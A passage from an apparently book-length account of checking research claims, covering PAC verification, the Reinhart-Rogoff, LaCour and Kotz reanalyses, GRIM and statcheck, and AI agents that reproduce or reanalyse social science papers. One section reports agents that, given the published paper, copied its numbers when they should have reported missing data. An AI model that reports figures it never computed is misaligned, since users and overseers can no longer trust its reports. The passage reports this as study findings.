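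This is why people can check the certificate against populations that the producer never studied. Suppose the procedure provably finds a good rule whenever all its answers are within five points of the truth. A town that accepts the certificate then knows, with high probability, that the rule is good for its own jobseekers, even if the producer used national data or made the answers up. A rejection is less informative. Some answers may not match because the town has more young people than the country as a whole, but the rule could still work well there.

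The procedure has to be specified exactly, which is a problem for research that relies on an analyst's judgment. A checker could test every number the analyst reported, but couldn't repeat the analyst's judgment calls to confirm that the numbers lead to the conclusion. Procedures that use randomness need extra cryptography, and Ngo and Kim's method for handling them works only if the random choices occur in a small number of stages.

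### Samples, computing time and social data

All these methods require the checker to have trustworthy samples from the right population. Herman and Rothblum note that verification is impossible without any access to that population. A random sample of 3,700 people is expensive, and people who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree. If the producer and the checker both draw names from a register that omits homeless people, the conclusion can pass the check and still be wrong for the whole population. For claims about the past, such as how jobseekers fared in the 2008 recession, the checker can't collect a new sample and needs records from the time.

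Ngo and Kim's certificates save data but not computing time, because the checker has to rerun the whole procedure. Ngo and Kim also prove that a large general saving is impossible for a broad class of protocols based on such questions. Testing k answers takes about log k samples, but checking that a rule is nearly the best in its family takes at least about √d samples, so the number of questions must grow exponentially with √d.

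The guarantee covers patterns in the population, not their causes. A certificate could show that people who attended a training scheme earn more than people who didn't, but the reason may be that more employable people chose to attend. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that PAC verification could help with studies that adjust for other explanations. If a study links playing the accordion to cancer, a checker might confirm that no rule giving more weight to age predicts cancer better. The check would cover only explanations the researchers had measured and included in the family of rules.

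Goldwasser and colleagues also propose using PAC verification for negative results, such as the claim that no genetic variant on a particular chromosome is associated with a disease. They hope future protocols will support these uses. Herman and Rothblum cite public policy, medicine and finance as motivation, but their results are also theorems. No one appears to have published a use of these protocols on social data.

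Held-out data is much easier to use. A statistical office could release a random half of a survey, keep the other half, and test researchers' claims on it. If the researchers submitted 10,000 final claims about shares of the population, about 2,580 held-back responses would be enough to estimate all the shares to within five percentage points. The office would have to withhold the results until every claim had been submitted, because researchers who saw them could adjust their later claims to fit the held-back half.

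## Quick checks that overturned influential studies

A checker can sometimes show that a published conclusion is wrong or fragile using only the data behind it, without the expense of drawing a new sample. Critics did this to three influential studies, on government debt, prejudice and climate change. In the first two cases, the decisive work took less than two weeks.

### Government debt and economic growth

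In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a six-page paper. One part of it covered 20 rich countries since 1946. It reported that their economies grew by between 2.8% and 4.1% on average in years when government debt was below 90% of GDP, but shrank by 0.1% in years when it was above 90%.

Governments were then deciding how quickly to cut the deficits left by the financial crisis. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013) reports that Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was the only evidence on debt and growth cited in the budget plan the US House of Representatives passed in 2013. George Osborne, the British chancellor, and Olli Rehn of the European Commission also cited it often.

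Herndon and colleagues first tried to reproduce the averages from data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, but couldn't because the website didn't show which series and years the paper had used. Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet on 4 April 2013, and Herndon and colleagues posted their critique on 15 April. A formula that should have averaged rows 30 to 49 stopped at row 44, which dropped five countries. The spreadsheet also omitted several early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and gave every country the same weight, however many years its debt had been above 90%.

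| Country | Years with debt above 90% of GDP | Average growth in those years | Figure in the published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | none |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | none |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | none |
| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
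| United States | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |

Anyone can redo the central calculation from this table. The seven figures in the last column average −0.1%, but weighting each of the 110 years equally gives 2.2%. New Zealand's −7.9% covers only 1951 and is a copying error for −7.6%.

Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) calculate in *Errata* that fixing the famous spreadsheet formula raises the average by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the understatement came from New Zealand, whose single bad year counted as much as Britain's 19 years. This resulted from both weighting countries equally and omitting the early years. Either choice alone gives an average of 1.9%, while the two together give 0.3%.

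*FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique* (Rogoff, 2013) accepts the coding error but calls it minor and attributes most of the gap to the weighting. It defends equal weighting as normal practice that stops one country's peculiarities from dominating. This is reasonable, and Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year. But equal weighting distorted the result so much only because four of New Zealand's five years were missing, and the errata describe two of those omissions as another coding mistake.

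Rogoff also points out that the original paper gave three other estimates, including a median, that were close to the critics' own. Even in the critics' figures, growth was a percentage point lower with debt above 90% than with debt between 60% and 90%. The check removed the apparent sudden collapse in growth but didn't settle the correct average. Reinhart and Rogoff's corrected figure is either 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two historical sources they use for New Zealand. No version of the average could show whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt.

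### Changing minds on the doorstep

In December 2014 *Science* published an experiment by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and Donald Green, a professor at Columbia University. They reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer towards gay people, and that the change lasted over a year. The *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* covered the result.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who were also graduate students, admired the study and wanted to extend it. The timeline in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) begins with their surprise at how consistent the voters' answers in the posted data were over time and how many people had agreed to take part. They set their doubts aside until May 2015, when fewer people responded to their own pilot study. On 15 May they contacted the survey firm they believed had done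 the original work, which told them it knew nothing about the project. They went back to the data the same day, and four days later they and the statistician Peter Aronow posted their report.

The voters had rated their feelings towards gay people from 0 to 100. LaCour and Green described two separate groups from Los Angeles County, recruited partly through referrals, so neither should have looked like the whole country. But the ratings were almost identical to those in a national survey from 2012. At every point on the scale, the share at or below that rating differed by less than one percentage point. When the critics compared the ratings with a national election study and with surveys from Philadelphia and Miami, the largest gap in each comparison was between 17 and 28 percentage points.

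The later ratings also lacked the usual cluster at 50. People asked for a number from 0 to 100 often choose 50, and many did so in the first round, but the cluster then disappeared. Each later round looked like the first with random numbers from a bell curve added. Broockman and colleagues showed that sampling the national survey and adding such noise would reproduce the irregularities almost exactly, though they stressed that no single irregularity was conclusive.

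Green asked *Science* to retract the paper on 19 May. By then, according to the report, LaCour had admitted to falsely describing some of the data collection. *Science* retracted the paper on 28 May without LaCour's agreement. Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections* (2015) reports that the journal did so partly because the paper had misrepresented how respondents were paid. iMediaEthics' *Mike LaCour responds to Fabrication Claims against Same-Sex Marriage Study* (2015) reports that LaCour published a response on 29 May but still declined to give Green the respondents' contact details, citing "institutional policy".

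The check discredited the data, but Broockman and Kalla said in Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) that the retraction hadn't disproved the original hypothesis. In their own experiment, run after the check, conversations averaging ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still present three months later.

### The cost of climate change

In April 2024 *Nature* published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). Using data on past weather and regional economic growth, they estimated that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. With high emissions, the loss would reach about 62% by 2100, roughly three times what earlier studies had found. The NGFS, a network of central banks and financial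 supervisors, used the results in its climate scenarios (NGFS 2025).

Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang repeated the analysis, leaving out a different country each time. Only leaving out Uzbekistan made much difference. The estimated loss for 2100 then fell from 62% to 23%, and the loss for 2050 from 19% to 6%, as Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error* reports. The data had Uzbekistan's GDP falling by almost 90% in 2000, whereas World Bank figures for the past 40 years show no decline larger than 0.2%. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), someone had converted the figures for 1995–1999 with the wrong kind of exchange rate, which created a false jump where the data switched to the next source.

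Recalculating a result with one input left out at a time takes little thought and, once the data and code are ready, little work. For the seven country averages in the debt study, it takes about a minute. Omitting New Zealand raises the overall figure from −0.1% to 1.2%, while omitting any other country leaves it between −0.6% and 0.3%.

Omitting Uzbekistan shows how much the result depends on one country, but not what the result should be. Uzbekistan belongs in the data, with correct figures, and omitting it doesn't fix any other faults in the model. The revised paper corrected the Uzbek figures, removed growth rates that compared two different sources, and added a control for long-term trends. Its new estimate for mid-century was 17%. The likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%, which puts the critics' 6% at the bottom of the new range.

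Hsiang objected that the authors had changed the method to get the answer they wanted, while PIK says that each change responded to a criticism. The original method clearly needed changing, but when researchers choose new controls after seeing the original result, a similar new result isn't independent support for it. *Nature* considered the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025, planning to resubmit a new version.

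A separate criticism was about uncertainty. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, used the authors' public data and code to examine the model's errors, meaning the part of each region's growth that it failed to explain. The authors had divided each country into about 20 regions on average and treated the errors in different regions as independent. In fact, errors in regions of the same country had an average correlation of 0.65. For a simple average of m regions whose errors have correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent regions is

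$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Twenty regions with a correlation of 0.65 provide only about as much information as 1.5 independent regions. The formula behind this figure doesn't apply exactly to the climate study, which estimated relationships instead of averages, but it shows why adding regions can add much less information than it seems to. When Schötz allowed for the correlation, the results were no longer statistically significant. Losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable only after 2100, instead of in 2049.

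The revision allows for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. In an email to a journalist, PIK (2025) explained that correlations decay with distance, and that the revision also shows the uncertainty with regions grouped by country. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the 500 km approach still misses many strong correlations, because regions in the same economy are linked. Schötz measured a correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart, but only 0.17 between closer regions in different countries.

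As with the imprecise study of a training scheme in an earlier section, the lack of significance doesn't mean that the damage is small.

### Checks that need only the published numbers

Some checks don't require the data. If 28 people answer a question with whole numbers, the total is a whole number, so the mean must be a multiple of 1/28. A total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and 146 gives 5.21. A paper that reports a mean of 5.19 for these people must contain a mistake, though the mistake could be in the number of people rather than the mean.

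Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced this check in 2016 as the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". With 28 people, a mean can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so the test would catch about 72% of means that someone had made up at random. With 100 people or more, every pair is possible, so the test can't detect any made-up means. Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71 of them. About half of those contained at least one impossible mean. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each confirming at least one error.

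The same reasoning works for data that researchers have transformed. Economists often compress large numbers with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 0.88 and 1.44, so a column of transformed counts can't contain 0.5. Fitzgerald, whose audit of "no effect" claims came up earlier, found many irregularities in a study of whether arrests and convictions reduce terrorism. The study's main outcome was supposed to be transformed this way.

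A program called statcheck looks for contradictions in the results of significance tests. Suppose a paper reports a t-statistic of 1.80 with 28 degrees of freedom (a number related to the sample size) and a p-value of 0.04. The first two numbers imply a p-value of about 0.08, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. But 0.04 would be correct if the researchers tested for an effect in only one direction and forgot to say so.

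Michèle Nuijten and colleagues (2016) used the program statcheck to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. About half the articles had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and in one in eight the mismatch may have changed the conclusion. Statcheck can read only results written in the standard format for psychology, so it is of little use for most economics papers.

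### AI systems that look for errors

Language models can look for mistakes that no fixed rule covers, such as a sign error in a derivation or a graph that contradicts the text. Guijin Son and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 83 papers with 91 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The best model found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. Some of the other problems it reported may have been real errors that nobody had listed.

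Later in 2025 Federico Bianchi and colleagues got much better results when they used a newer model to look for clear-cut mistakes in published AI research. Experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible mistakes they reviewed, so 17% were false alarms. Most of the mistakes were fairly minor, though, and this success rate doesn't account for mistakes the model missed. AI companies have since replaced the models in both tests, and current ones probably do better.

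Even a good detector will produce many false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 5% of papers contain an error that changes the conclusion, and an AI system flags 80% of those papers and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 papers, it will correctly flag 40 and wrongly flag 95. If a person can assess each flag in five minutes, finding the 40 serious errors takes about 11 hours, which is well worth the effort. If each flag takes an expert a whole day, finding the same errors takes 135 days.

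### A simple mistake that took years to establish

In 2006, researchers at Duke University reported that the activity of certain genes could predict which cancer drugs would work for a patient. Duke began clinical trials that used these predictions to choose treatments. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, tried to work out how the Duke team had made the predictions. The published data were poorly labelled and the description of the method was incomplete, so they tried different procedures until they found ones that reproduced the published results.

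Some gene lists were off by one row, which put the wrong gene names next to the measurements. The Duke team also appeared to have swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" for some drugs, so the method could have steered patients towards drugs that were unlikely to help them. The team defended its work when Baggerly and Coombes first criticised it in 2007. Duke suspended the trials after Baggerly and Coombes published a full reconstruction in 2009, but restarted them in early 2010 after an outside review. The trials stopped again that summer, when a newsletter reported false claims in the lead researcher's CV. The team retracted the original paper in 2011.

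A formula that stops five rows early and a list that is off by one row are equally simple mistakes. Herndon and colleagues could read the faulty formula in the spreadsheet, whereas Baggerly and Coombes had to infer the mistakes from their effects. How hard a mistake is to find therefore depends heavily on the records the producer keeps and shares, not only on how complicated the mistake is.

### What the cheap checks could have missed

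The quick checks had different advantages, and each would have missed errors of another kind.

| Check | What made it cheap | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculating the debt averages | The authors' working spreadsheet | Errors in the historical growth figures |
| Comparing the canvassing data with a national survey | Posted data and a known source to compare them with | Invented data that didn't copy a known source |
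| Leaving out one country at a time | Public data and code, and one country with a very large influence | Smaller errors spread over many countries |
| GRIM | Whole-number answers from a small sample | A wrong mean that happens to be possible |
| statcheck | Published numbers that have to agree | An unsuitable test, correctly calculated |

Public data doesn't always make a claim easy to check. Reinhart and Rogoff posted their data in 2010, which Rogoff says their journal didn't require, but the critics still needed the working spreadsheet three years later. Checking can also depend on luck. Broockman and Kalla found the national survey only because someone had posted a copy with an unrelated article.

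Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a study is right. Broockman and colleagues first reran part of LaCour and Green's analysis on the posted data and got the published estimate of 6.8 points. The arithmetic was correct, but the data weren't as described. Someone who invents individual answers and calculates their mean correctly will also pass GRIM.

Passing a quick check can be weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose 20% of papers in a field have a serious error, and a quick check catches 30% of those errors. If a paper passes, the chance that it has a serious error falls only from 20% to 15%, by the formula used for the beetle traps in an earlier section.

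The famous cases are also weak evidence of how common errors are or how easy they are to find. People looked closely at these studies because they were influential, and in two cases because the results were surprising. One of *Nature*'s reviewers had found the climate estimates "unintuitively large" before approving the paper. A similar mistake that produced an ordinary-looking number might have gone unnoticed. Studies whose data were never shared are mostly missing too, since critics had no data to check.

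Broockman compares blatant fraud to plane crashes, which get far more attention than their share of the harm warrants. In Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), Broockman does not rank fraud among the top five reasons research is less truthful than it could be, and considers selective use of data a bigger problem. Kalla worries more about sloppiness. Honest calculation errors still get into leading journals. In September 2026, such errors led to the retraction of a *Nature* paper on how much the atmosphere's demand for water worsens droughts, according to Retraction Watch's *Oxford researchers retract Nature paper on ‘atmospheric thirst’ for calculation errors* (2026). To estimate how often published results contain calculation errors, researchers have to recheck many studies that weren't picked because they looked suspicious.

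## Repeating an analysis on the same data

Several large projects have rechecked studies that nobody had flagged as suspicious. Some attempted a *reproduction*, which means obtaining the reported results again from the same data. Others ran *robustness checks*, which re-estimate a result on the same data using other defensible methods of analysis. Both usually take fewer resources than a *replication*, which tests the claim on data that the original study didn't use.

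### Three checks and the errors they catch

Suppose a paper reports that a training scheme raises yearly earnings by £500. The paper says the researchers left out people over 60, but a typo in their code left out everyone over 50.

The easiest check is to run the authors' code on their data. Here it gives £500 again, because the code still contains the mistake. The check would have caught a missing file or a number copied wrongly into the paper.

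A second, slower check is to write new code from the paper's description. A checker who follows the description will keep people in their fifties and might get £300. The checker may have misread the paper, so someone then has to compare the two programs to find the source of the disagreement.

Re-estimating the effect under other reasonable choices is the check that takes the most work. For example, there may be no strong reason to prefer an age limit of 60 to one of 55 or 65. If the estimate is £300 with one limit and £20 with another, the conclusion depends on a decision that most readers would have skipped over. This check can expose a fragile result even when the code matches the paper's description.

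### What human teams found

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) covers 110 articles from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. Most of the teams that repeated the analyses chose an article themselves, often from a short list, but only 3.6% chose one because they doubted its main results.

The teams reproduced the published results 85% of the time. They fixed problems such as wrong file paths and missing software packages, and didn't count these as failures. In the remaining cases, some code or data was missing, the code didn't run, or it gave inconsistent results.

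The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies. Since only 15% failed to reproduce, roughly one study in ten must have contained an error and still reproduced. The worst errors included large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabeled treatment variable. In 23 cases a team rewrote the analysis in different statistical software, and they found major differences in three studies and minor ones in ten.

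When the teams made different analytical choices, 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and kept their direction. The share was 78% when they changed the control variables and 45% when they changed how the outcome was measured, though the 45% is based on only 96 estimates.

The median re-estimated effect was 99% of the published one, so the typical result barely shrank when it was reanalysed. Many estimates can lose significance without shrinking much if they started close to the threshold. An estimate 2.1 standard errors from zero is significant at the 5% level, but not if the standard error grows by a tenth. Published results were unusually common just above the threshold, while the re-estimates were not. Brodeur and colleagues take this as strong evidence that significant results were more likely to get published.

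The 85% is probably close to the best rate in social science today, because these journals have unusually strict rules. The 72% may also be too high, since more experienced teams found less robustness.

SCORE, a large research programme on the credibility of social and behavioural science, studied older papers from a wider range of journals. Miske and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, sampled 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Only 24% of these papers had data available. Of the 143 papers the project assessed, 53.6% reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately.

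This doesn't mean that researchers used to make more mistakes. In the journals that Brodeur and colleagues covered, the share of papers with a folder of replication materials rose from 59% in 2014 to about 90% in 2021–2023. Without the original code, a checker has to rewrite the analysis, and can fail because the paper's description of it was vague. SCORE also included fields where sharing code was less common than in economics.

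SCORE's robustness results are closer to the newer ones. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel et al., 2026) reports reanalyses of 100 studies by 507 analysts, who chose their own methods. About 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% were inconclusive or found no effect, and 2% found the opposite effect. But only 34% came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size.

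### AI agents that run the authors' code

AI coding agents are language models that can read files, write programs and run them. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two such agents the data and code from 54 papers. The agents had to answer 221 questions, such as what a particular coefficient was. The researchers had first run the code three times and kept only results that matched the paper every time, so a wrong answer was the agent's error.

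Anthropic's Claude Code answered 93.4% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every answer right for 78.0% of the papers and Codex for 35.8%, a wider gap because a single wrong answer rules out a paper. Codex often failed on practical obstacles, such as code that referred to a folder on the authors' computer.

For ten of the questions, the necessary data was missing and the right answer was "No Data". Both agents recognised this every time when they had only the code and data. The researchers then repeated the test with the published paper included. In a third version, they also told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the published ones.

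| What the agent received | Claude Code, all questions | Codex, all questions | Claude Code, missing data | Codex, missing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| The paper as well | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The paper and the nudge | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

With the paper available, the agents sometimes took the number from the text when they should have reported that they couldn't calculate it. The nudge seems to have made this worse for Codex but not for Claude Code. However, each agent gave only 30 answers, from three runs of ten questions. Claude Code's apparent improvement from 63.3% to 70.0% is a difference of two answers, while Codex went from 27 correct answers to 18.

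A reproduction is therefore weaker evidence when the agent has seen the published number. The instruction that caused trouble was also fairly ordinary. A journal editor could easily ask an assistant to "verify that these results reproduce" without meaning anything improper.

### Rewriting an analysis without the code

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, hid the published numbers because agents that could see the results in early versions of their system often copied them. In the final version, a language model extracts a description of the methods and blank copies of the tables from the paper. A separate agent receives these and the data, then writes new code to fill in the tables.

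The researchers tried seven combinations of language model and agent software on 48 papers that human checkers had already reproduced. Among the coefficients that the agents produced, between 75% and 91% had the same sign as the original, but always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. On a more demanding test, more than 80% of the best agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the original estimates, using the original standard errors.

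Many disagreements came from gaps in the papers. For example, one data set used the code 200 for Democrats, but the paper didn't mention this. One agent assumed the code was 100, while another guessed correctly. An AI system that traced the disagreements to their causes attributed them most often to the papers and next most often to the agents. People reviewed 53 of the disagreements it had flagged and confirmed that 49 were meaningful, but they agreed with the stated cause in only 33 of those.

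The agents' results also varied between runs. When two of the agents repeated the task on 20 papers, between 25% and 32% of the compared coefficients differed between runs by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, gave an agent more freedom. For each of 180 SCORE studies, it received a claim, the paper and the data, and had to choose and run one reasonable test. In the 169 studies where it produced a usable estimate, it reached the original conclusion in 80% but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in only 24%. Some of these studies had only data from a later replication, which partly explains why so few estimates were that close.

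Removing the methods section from the paper left the 24% unchanged, and providing only the abstract lowered it to 22%. The agent apparently worked out a sensible analysis from the claim and the data, and made little use of the authors' description. Such a reanalysis can be a useful robustness check, but it is a poor test of whether the authors did what they reported.

### Trying many analyses at once

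A *multiverse analysis* re-estimates a claim under every combination of a set of defensible choices. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, used AI agents to do this for 324 papers. The papers all relied on one of 13 natural experiments, which are events that affect some firms or people and not others, such as a law that only certain states adopt. For each paper, the process worked as follows:

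1. An agent rebuilt the data if necessary and tried to reproduce the main estimate.
2. Another agent listed the choices that could affect it. The median paper had 26 of them. Even with only two options each, 26 choices would make 67 million combinations.
3. An auditing agent rejected invalid options and selected the four to eight choices it considered most important. It did this before any agent had estimated the alternatives.
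4. An agent estimated every remaining combination, and a separate agent checked the code.

The median paper had 192 combinations, or specifications, and the whole project had 62,409. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates. On average, 25% of a paper's specifications gave an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. Another 43% gave an effect in that direction but weren't significant, and about a third gave an effect in the opposite direction.

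The 42% isn't directly comparable with the 85% that human teams achieved, because Gao and Xiao's agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers. They usually had to rebuild the data from current versions of databases that may have changed since the original analysis. When they had the authors' data or code, they reproduced 15 of 18 estimates, or 83%. Of the estimates that didn't reproduce and had known sample sizes, 87% used a sample whose size differed from the original by more than 1%. Many of these failures probably reflect different data rather than mistakes by the authors.

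The 25% figure has the same problem, because a multiverse built on the wrong sample is weak evidence about the original claim. For the papers whose main estimate did reproduce, the average was 41%. The auditor also picked the choices most likely to matter, so a random selection would probably have produced a higher figure.

A true effect need not be statistically significant in every specification. Suppose the training scheme really does raise earnings by £500, and researchers using tax records estimate this with a standard error of £200. The estimate is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so it is significant. If a less accurate survey of earnings doubles the standard error to £400, the same £500 estimate is no longer significant. If half the specifications use the survey, half could fail for that reason alone. The share of specifications with significant results is therefore not the probability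 that the claim is true. Gao and Xiao warn against expecting every result to pass every check, and point out that this standard would also encourage authors to report only the checks that worked.

The results are more useful for showing where a claim is fragile. In 16% of the papers, a single choice decided the outcome, meaning the claim held in at least half of the specifications under one option and in at most a tenth under another. One such paper studied a law that states had adopted at different times. The auditor accepted three of the statistical methods developed for this situation. The claim held in 100% of the specifications with one method, 81% with another, and 2% with the third. A reader who knows this can ask which method suits that law.

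Ordinary robustness tables may give too favourable an impression because they usually change one thing at a time. Among reproduced claims whose original specification the agents could identify, 81% held under that specification with the auditor's preferred significance test. The share that held fell to an average of 64% with one choice changed and 47% with three or more. The papers also did not mention 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening.

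### How much cheaper checking has become

The human teams in the study by Brodeur and colleagues spent an average of 13 active days on each article. At that rate, the 324 papers in Gao and Xiao's project would have taken one team almost 17 working years. Two researchers completed the project with AI agents, and they describe the method as inexpensive.

Holtdirk and colleagues limited each run to $5 and ran each study five times, so their main analysis cost at most $25 per study in AI fees. If a day of a researcher's time costs $400, 13 days cost $5,200, about 200 times as much.

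That ratio exaggerates the saving, because the agent tested only one claim per study, which people had already written out in a standard form, while the human teams examined many estimates, looked for mistakes in the code, and wrote reports that averaged 19 pages. Better results can also cost more. In Kohler and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate agent took the longest and used by far the most tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies usually charge for. For the same paper, using twice as many output tokens was associated with a grade about 0.17 points higher on a five-point scale, although part of that reflects differences between agents.

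The main remaining cost is human judgment. If an expert needs a day to decide whether the disagreements matter, the check costs $425 in total and the saving is about twelvefold. Even free AI would then save only another $25. For a check that someone can rely on, a tenfold saving seems a more reasonable estimate than a two-hundredfold one, though it depends heavily on how long the expert takes.

The agents' own mistakes are one reason to keep the expert. Gao and Xiao's auditing agents found critical errors in 49 papers in the first round of checks. The agents fixed all of these, but 108 less severe problems remained, and some could change the estimates. The researchers ran each paper only once, so they don't know how much a second run would differ. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which AI-led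 teams were substantially worse than human teams at finding errors in data and code. Current agents may do better, but being able to reproduce a number doesn't show that they can notice when it is wrong.

AI doesn't make checking easier when the data is unavailable. Gao and Xiao began with 620 candidate papers. They lost 119 because the data was restricted, proprietary or collected by hand, and another 109 because they didn't have access to data that others could obtain. Nobody knows whether the missing papers are more or less reliable than the rest. If journals come to rely on automated checks, papers with private data will face less scrutiny than papers with public data, which would reward researchers for not sharing. A journal could reduce the problem by having someone with access to the data run the agent and release only its report.

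### When every number reproduces

A perfect reproduction still starts from whatever data the authors supplied. Only about 30% of the articles that Brodeur and colleagues examined came with both the raw data and the code that cleaned it. For the others, a checker can't tell whether the authors dropped the wrong people or merged two files incorrectly before the analysis began. Even the raw data may not be genuine, as in the canvassing study.

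Robustness checks can also miss a flaw that every specification shares. Suppose the people who joined the training scheme were more motivated than those who didn't, and would have earned £500 more than them even without the scheme. A checker can change the age limit, the control variables and the measure of earnings, but none of these changes adjusts for the difference in motivation if nobody recorded it. All 192 specifications could give an estimate close to £500 even if the scheme had no effect.

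## Repeating a study with new data

Because a replication uses new data, it can expose problems that rerunning the analysis can't, such as invented data or a pattern that arose by chance in one sample. But the checker has to repeat most of the original work. To replicate an experiment on a training scheme, researchers have to recruit jobseekers, train half of them, and wait to see what they earn. They don't have to think of the study or design it, but that may be a small part of the work. They often need more people than the original study did, because published estimates tend to overstate effects.

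### Why a check can need six times the sample

The SCORE programme ran replications as well as checks on the original data. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that the median effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

A study's *power* is the chance that it gives a statistically significant result if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% level. To detect a true correlation r, they need approximately

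$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh} r}\right)^2 + 3$$

people. The function artanh r is close to r for small correlations, and its standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the extra 0.84 makes this happen 80% of the time. More exact calculations give 123 people for a correlation of 0.25 and 782 for one of 0.10.

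A checker who assumes a published correlation of 0.25 is accurate will recruit 123 people. If the true correlation is 0.10, this replication has only about a 20% chance of a significant result, so it will probably fail even though the effect exists. To allow for that much inflation in the published estimate, the checker would need more than six times as many people.

Estimates can be inflated even when nobody has done anything wrong. The median original study in SCORE had 206 people, and at that size a correlation has to be at least about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant estimate will be more than a third too high, and the average significant estimate will be about 0.18. Journals mostly publish significant results. Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 papers were significant.

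### How SCORE's replications turned out

SCORE had 1,500 eligible papers from 2009 to 2018. Teams started replications of 198 of them and finished 164. They finished replications of 16% of the eligible psychology papers and 7% of those in political science. The programme had picked the papers at random, but a replication could go ahead only if a team had the skills, time and money for it. The results may therefore be weak evidence about studies that are expensive to repeat.

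Reviewers, often including an original author, commented on each replication plan in advance. The median sample was 545 people, and the median power to detect the original effect was 99.6%. Even so, only 49.3% of the papers replicated, meaning that the new result was significant and in the same direction as the original. About 40% gave no significant effect, and about 10% gave a significant effect in the opposite direction. Counting all 274 claims separately raises the success rate to 55.1%. Rates by field ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

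### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues applied 12 other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10. The table applies five of the criteria to this pair.

| Criterion | Verdict on the example | SCORE papers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined give a significant effect | Success | 74.8% |
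| The new estimate is within the range expected after allowing for chance error in both studies | Success, narrowly | 51.2% |
| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | Success | 49.3% |
| The new estimate is inside the original's 95% confidence interval | Failure | 38.6% |
| The original estimate is inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | Failure | 28.6% |

Each criterion has a drawback. Combining the original study with the replication counts the original result as evidence for itself, even though SCORE chose that result because it was positive. Requiring significance makes the verdict depend on the replication's sample size, since a large enough sample will make a trivially small effect significant. The two criteria based on confidence intervals can fail a replication for finding a larger effect than the original.

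Allowing for chance error in both studies is lenient towards small original studies. Suppose a study of 40 people finds a barely significant correlation of 0.32. A replication with 545 people could find a correlation of exactly zero and still count as a success, because the original estimate is so imprecise that the difference could be due to chance.

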